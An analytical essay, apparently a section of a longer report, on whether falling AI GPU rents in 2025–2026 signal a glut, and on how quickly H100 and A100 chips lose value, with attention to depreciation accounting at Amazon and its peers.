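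Some AI developers are also trying to get rid of servers they have rented. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that startups are doing so quietly, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. But subletting shows that a developer rented too much only if the developer accepts a loss. SemiAnalysis also saw renters subletting in March 2026, when GPUs were so scarce that renters could take advantage of the shortage by subletting spare ones at a profit.

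GPU rents may weaken in 2027. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres may also send some of those chips to American customers. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that growth in business spending on AI has slowed sharply even though usage has surged, because the price of using AI models has plunged. As those prices fall, AI companies can't keep paying higher rents unless they get much more work out of each GPU.

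### Whether tight credit is keeping rents high

Rents could also be high because lenders have become wary of financing new data centres. If neoclouds can't borrow cheaply, they build less, and existing GPUs stay expensive even if demand is weakening.

*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of about 7%, because its signed customers have strong credit ratings, but that investors in its ordinary bonds, which fund its next data centres, now want 15% to 16%. An extra eight percentage points on $1 billion of debt costs $80 million a year, which a neocloud needs higher rents to cover.

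However, the main increase in rents came months before the credit pullback that Rike and Buchanan describe in the autumn. Rents had already risen steeply by March 2026, and Ornn's indexes fell in November, after credit had tightened. Data centres take a long time to build, so expensive credit may keep rents up in 2027 by limiting new supply. Credit probably explains little of what happened before 2027, though server prices had already held back some construction in early 2026.

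### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be AWS's records of how many on-demand P5 hours went unsold in the months before the June 2025 cut. A high unsold share across its regions would confirm that AWS was responding to excess supply. If most hours were already rented, the cut would look more like an attempt to take customers from competitors.

The rent that SpaceX eventually gets for the 50,000 H200s will be better evidence of a glut or shortage in late 2026 than its asking price. It would also help to know whether startups are subletting their servers for less than they pay. AWS's next revisions to its Capacity Blocks rates also matter, because AWS is free to lower them. If it cut them while neoclouds reported more idle machines and one-year contract prices fell for several months, the case for a glut would be much stronger than it was in November.

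## Whether the cut showed that GPUs lose value quickly

A GPU's book value, its resale price and the rent it earns can fall at very different speeds.

Accounting depreciation spreads an asset's purchase price over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. Amazon uses the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. A $50,000 GPU costs $8,333 a year over six years, or $16,667 a year over three. An owner who chooses six years reports higher profits for the first three years than one who chooses three, and lower profits for the next three, but the total cost is the same. The newsletter The Dig quotes accounting guidance that describes depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation", so the amount left in the accounts need not match what the GPU would sell for.

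A GPU's resale value is what a buyer would pay for it today. Its economic life is the time until it costs more to run than it earns. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that a chip's value approaches zero at the end of its economic life, whatever the depreciation schedule.

Nvidia's V100, two generations older than the H100, shows how far resale value and economic life can diverge. A V100 that once cost about $10,000 now sells for a few hundred dollars, according to the newsletter Neural Foundry. But Microsoft kept renting out V100s until September 2025, eight years after the chip's launch, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*

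### The case for fast loss of value

The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) says the H100 came out in September 2022. Less than three years later, AWS cut the on-demand price of its H100 instances by 44%. AWS probably bought most of its H100s some time after the launch. If they were two years old on average and the cut reflected their loss of value, at that rate they would be worth nothing after about four and a half years. Amazon assumes a life of five or six years in its accounts.

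Newer chips also push down the rent of older ones. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does three times as much work in that hour as an old one. A customer who could use either would pay at most $2 an hour for the old chip. The old chip also uses more electricity for the same work, so its running costs take up more of that rent.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of overstating profits by extending the useful lives of their chips, a practice he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that companies buying Nvidia chips with a product cycle of two to three years should not lengthen their depreciation schedules. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, this could overstate Oracle's profits by about 27% and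 Meta's by about 21%, he estimated, according to a CNBC report in the Albany Advertiser.

Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, points out that Burry's charge is about reported earnings and is compatible with old GPUs keeping some commercial value. Showing that old GPUs still work therefore doesn't refute the charge.

GPU owners disagree about the chips' useful lives. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* compares CoreWeave, which depreciates its GPUs over six years, with Nebius, which depreciates similar chips over four. For the same purchase price, Nebius records 50% more depreciation each year.

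### Amazon's accounts

In its annual report for 2025, Amazon (2026) gives its servers and networking equipment a useful life of five to six years. The company has changed its estimates four times since 2020. The first change in the table comes from SiliconANGLE, and the later ones come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

| Effective | Change in useful life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
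|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Servers from 3 to 4 years | – |
| January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, networking equipment from 5 to 6 | $3.6 billion lower |
| January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | $3.2 billion lower |
| January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment from 6 to 5 years | $1.4 billion higher |

Burry wrote that all the hyperscalers had extended useful lives. Amazon had doubled its servers' useful life over four years, but partly reversed the increase ten months before Burry wrote this. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the reversal to faster technological development, particularly in AI. This is the best support in Amazon's documents for the view that AI hardware ages quickly, though Amazon does not identify the equipment or say whether it includes the A100 and H100 servers.

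The shorter useful life took effect five months before the price cut, so the cut did not cause it. Amazon still used a range of five to six years at the end of 2025, and evidently did not think the lower prices justified a life of three or four.

The change also had a fairly small effect on profits. It added $392 million to depreciation in the third quarter of 2025, when AWS had an operating income of $11.4 billion. But AWS's total depreciation rose 66% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its sales rose 28%.

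Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years around the time Amazon shortened that of some of its own. Critics took this as a sign that managers choose whatever number suits them. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) disagrees, because accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use an asset. Companies with different replacement plans can reasonably choose different useful lives.

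Resale value also narrows the gap in annual depreciation between short and long schedules. A company that plans to sell a $50,000 GPU for $20,000 after three years depreciates only the $30,000 difference, or $10,000 a year. It would depreciate $8,333 a year over six years with no resale value.

Cooper adds that managers have a reason to be realistic, since an estimated useful life that proves too long eventually leads to higher charges or a loss on early retirement. Amazon took about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges in late 2024 on equipment it had decided to retire early. According to the newsletter Deep Quarry, Amazon expected early retirements to reduce its 2025 operating income by another $0.6 billion. But by the time a company takes such a charge, it has already reported the higher profits from earlier years.

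### The cost of an H100-hour

How long a GPU must last depends on what it cost and what it earns. Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, give a formula for the hourly share of the purchase price:

cost per hour = purchase price ÷ (years × 8,760 × utilisation)

A year has 8,760 hours. The purchase price used here is $50,000 for an H100 and its share of the server. This is on the high side, since Zeoli uses $40,000 for an H100 bought in 2023, including its share of networking and storage.

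The owner also pays to run the GPU. Zeoli estimates this cost at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is electricity and the rest is space in a data centre. His breakdown is for an A100, but he uses the same total for the H100. The H100 draws more power, though doubling the electricity cost would add only $0.05 an hour.

| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost per hour, full use | $0.95 | $1.90 |
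| With running costs | $1.35 | $2.30 |
| Purchase cost per hour, 70% use | $1.36 | $2.72 |
| With running costs | $1.76 | $3.12 |

A customer on a one-year contract pays for every hour, so the full-use figures are the right comparison for contract rents. In October 2025, the typical contract rent was $1.70 an hour. That covered the cost of an H100 over six years but not over three, and an owner would have needed about 4.4 years to recover $50,000. By March 2026, the rent was $2.35 and the owner needed only 2.9 years. The higher rent shortened the payback period without making the chip more durable, so the payback period is a poor measure of how long an H100 lasts.

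These costs leave out staff, interest and any profit, so a real owner needs a higher rent or more time. The figures in Rogers' comparison of renting and owning imply a cost of about $2.75 per GPU-hour for a typical company, more than either full-use figure in the table.

AWS's on-demand price is far above all of these costs. At $6.88 an hour, AWS could recover $50,000 and the running costs within three years by selling about a third of the hours. The reduced price would therefore pay for an H100 even over the short life that critics propose, provided AWS could find customers for those hours.

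### Why a lower price does not shorten a GPU's life

A company can't recover a GPU's purchase price by switching it off, so it should keep renting the GPU out as long as the rent exceeds the costs it could avoid by stopping. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that any margin above those costs is better than leaving a powered and cooled server idle.

An H100 rented at $1.70 an hour, near the bottom of the market, still earned more than four times its running costs. Rents would have had to fall by another 76% before switching it off saved money, and AWS's cut left its prices far above that level.

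A lower rent makes the GPU a worse investment, and it can lead to a write-down, in which a company lowers an asset's value in its accounts. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that under American accounting rules, a company must write equipment down if the cash it expects from using and selling it is less than its value in the accounts. A $50,000 H100 depreciated evenly over six years is still valued at $25,000 after three. If the owner can rent it out continuously for three more years, the rent has to stay above $1.35 an hour to avoid a write-down. The typical contract rent was still above that in October 2025. Companies usually test assets in groups, so profitable GPUs can hide losses on others.

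A GPU's economic life can end while it still covers its running costs if the data centre has no spare electricity, because the old server takes up power that a newer one could use to earn more. The owner then has to compare the old GPU's income with what a replacement would earn after covering its purchase price. The more expensive or scarce new chips are, the later it makes sense to replace the old one.

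The size of AWS's cut is also a poor measure of ageing because AWS rarely changes its on-demand prices. According to Zeoli, AWS launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and the June 2025 cut lowered its price by 33%. If AWS had not changed the price in between, the A100 would take about 15 years to lose all its value at that rate, which is longer than anyone in the debate thinks a GPU lasts. About half of the H100's cut probably corrected a price that had become too high relative to the H200's.

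### Old GPUs that still earn money

GPU owners and Nvidia point to the income that old chips still bring in. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that when one H100 contract expired, the company immediately re-leased the chips at 95% of the original price. *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News* reports this and his statement that CoreWeave's A100s were fully booked.

The renewal is useful evidence because it came when one-year rents were close to their low, before the shortage of 2026. But it is a single contract that CoreWeave chose to mention. If the first customer had received a large discount for a long commitment, 95% of the original price could still have been a modest rent. Later renewals at the full original rate, including some that SemiAnalysis says run through 2028, came when customers had few alternatives.

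The A100 has a longer record. Zeoli puts its rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour after six years, about three times its running costs. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029, nine years after AWS began renting out the chip. The A100 has therefore outlasted a three-year economic life, but its rent has fallen by about 18% a year since AWS's launch price. Blockworks' *Friday charts* reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, but a GPU in constant use can still earn much less than it once did.

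Cloud companies have kept older chips for similar periods. Zeoli reports that Google and Microsoft retired Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, and that Google shut down its last P100s after nine. GPUs also seem to break rarely. On a research cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, operators replaced cards at annual rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. Those rates are based on only six replaced cards, and the H100 data cover less than five months.

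Software can also extend a chip's life by letting it do more work per hour. The research firm Alpine Macro made this argument about the A100 in reply to Burry, according to Fortune (2025). But better software protects the A100's rental price only if newer chips don't gain more from it.

In October 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, used Ornn's data to compare GPU rents with the straight-line decline to zero that a six-year depreciation schedule assumes. Rents were between 9% and 143% above that line. This is strong evidence against a collapse in rents, but a chip 9% above the line would end up 8% below it if its rent fell 16%, as Ornn's H200 index did from its November peak. The comparison also depends on the starting rent and on a month when GPUs were scarce.

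### When the income arrives

Even if six years is the right useful life, straight-line depreciation could still overstate early profits. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought for $40,000 in the second half of 2023 and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He assumes it will earn about $12,000 in each of the next three. About half of the six-year total of $101,000 comes in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation is $6,667 every year.

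He compares this with sum-of-years-digits depreciation, which would charge $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the last. These charges follow the income much more closely.

The difference matters most for companies buying many new GPUs, because most of their chips are young. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation takes up 31% of the fleet's net cash if the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% if it doesn't grow. Profit margins would therefore shrink when growth stopped, even if every GPU lasted six years. This means Burry could be right that current profits are too high even if he is wrong about how long GPUs last.

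But the example depends heavily on the purchase date. Someone who bought in 2023 earned the very high rents of the first H100 shortage. An owner who put an H100 on one-year contracts in October 2025 could have renewed at a higher rent a year later, so the income would have risen as the GPU aged.

### Durability or scarcity

High rents during a shortage show that customers will use old GPUs when they can't get enough new ones, but not what those GPUs would earn if new ones were plentiful. Ornn's H100 rent rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September 2026, and 정 attributes this to companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older GPUs. Burry (2026), in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III*, accepts that demand is strong but thinks a temporary phase of training and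 benchmarking has distorted it.

The second half of 2025 is a better test, because GPUs were easier to find and Blackwell chips were already arriving. In October, one-year H100 contracts still brought in several times the chip's running costs. This makes an economic life of only three years unlikely for the H100. It supports a six-year life much less strongly, because most H100s were then less than three years old.

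Renewal data would be most useful if it covered whole fleets. Owners would need to publish the old and new rents, the length of each contract and the share of GPUs left unrented. An average renewal rent well above running costs, while new chips were plentiful, would be good evidence that GPUs lose value slowly.

Resale prices are harder to use. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and swings with shortages and gluts. Cape Fear Advisors adds that a loose card has a different value from one installed in a working data centre, and that some neoclouds' loan agreements forbid them to sell their GPU servers. A low resale price could mean that few buyers have the power and cooling to run the chip, even though its current owner can still rent it out profitably.

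Retirement dates would measure economic life more directly, especially if companies said whether they replaced the GPUs because of faults, low rents or a need to free up electricity. The most useful figures from AWS would be the age at which it retires A100 and H100 servers and a separate useful life for GPUs in Amazon's accounts.
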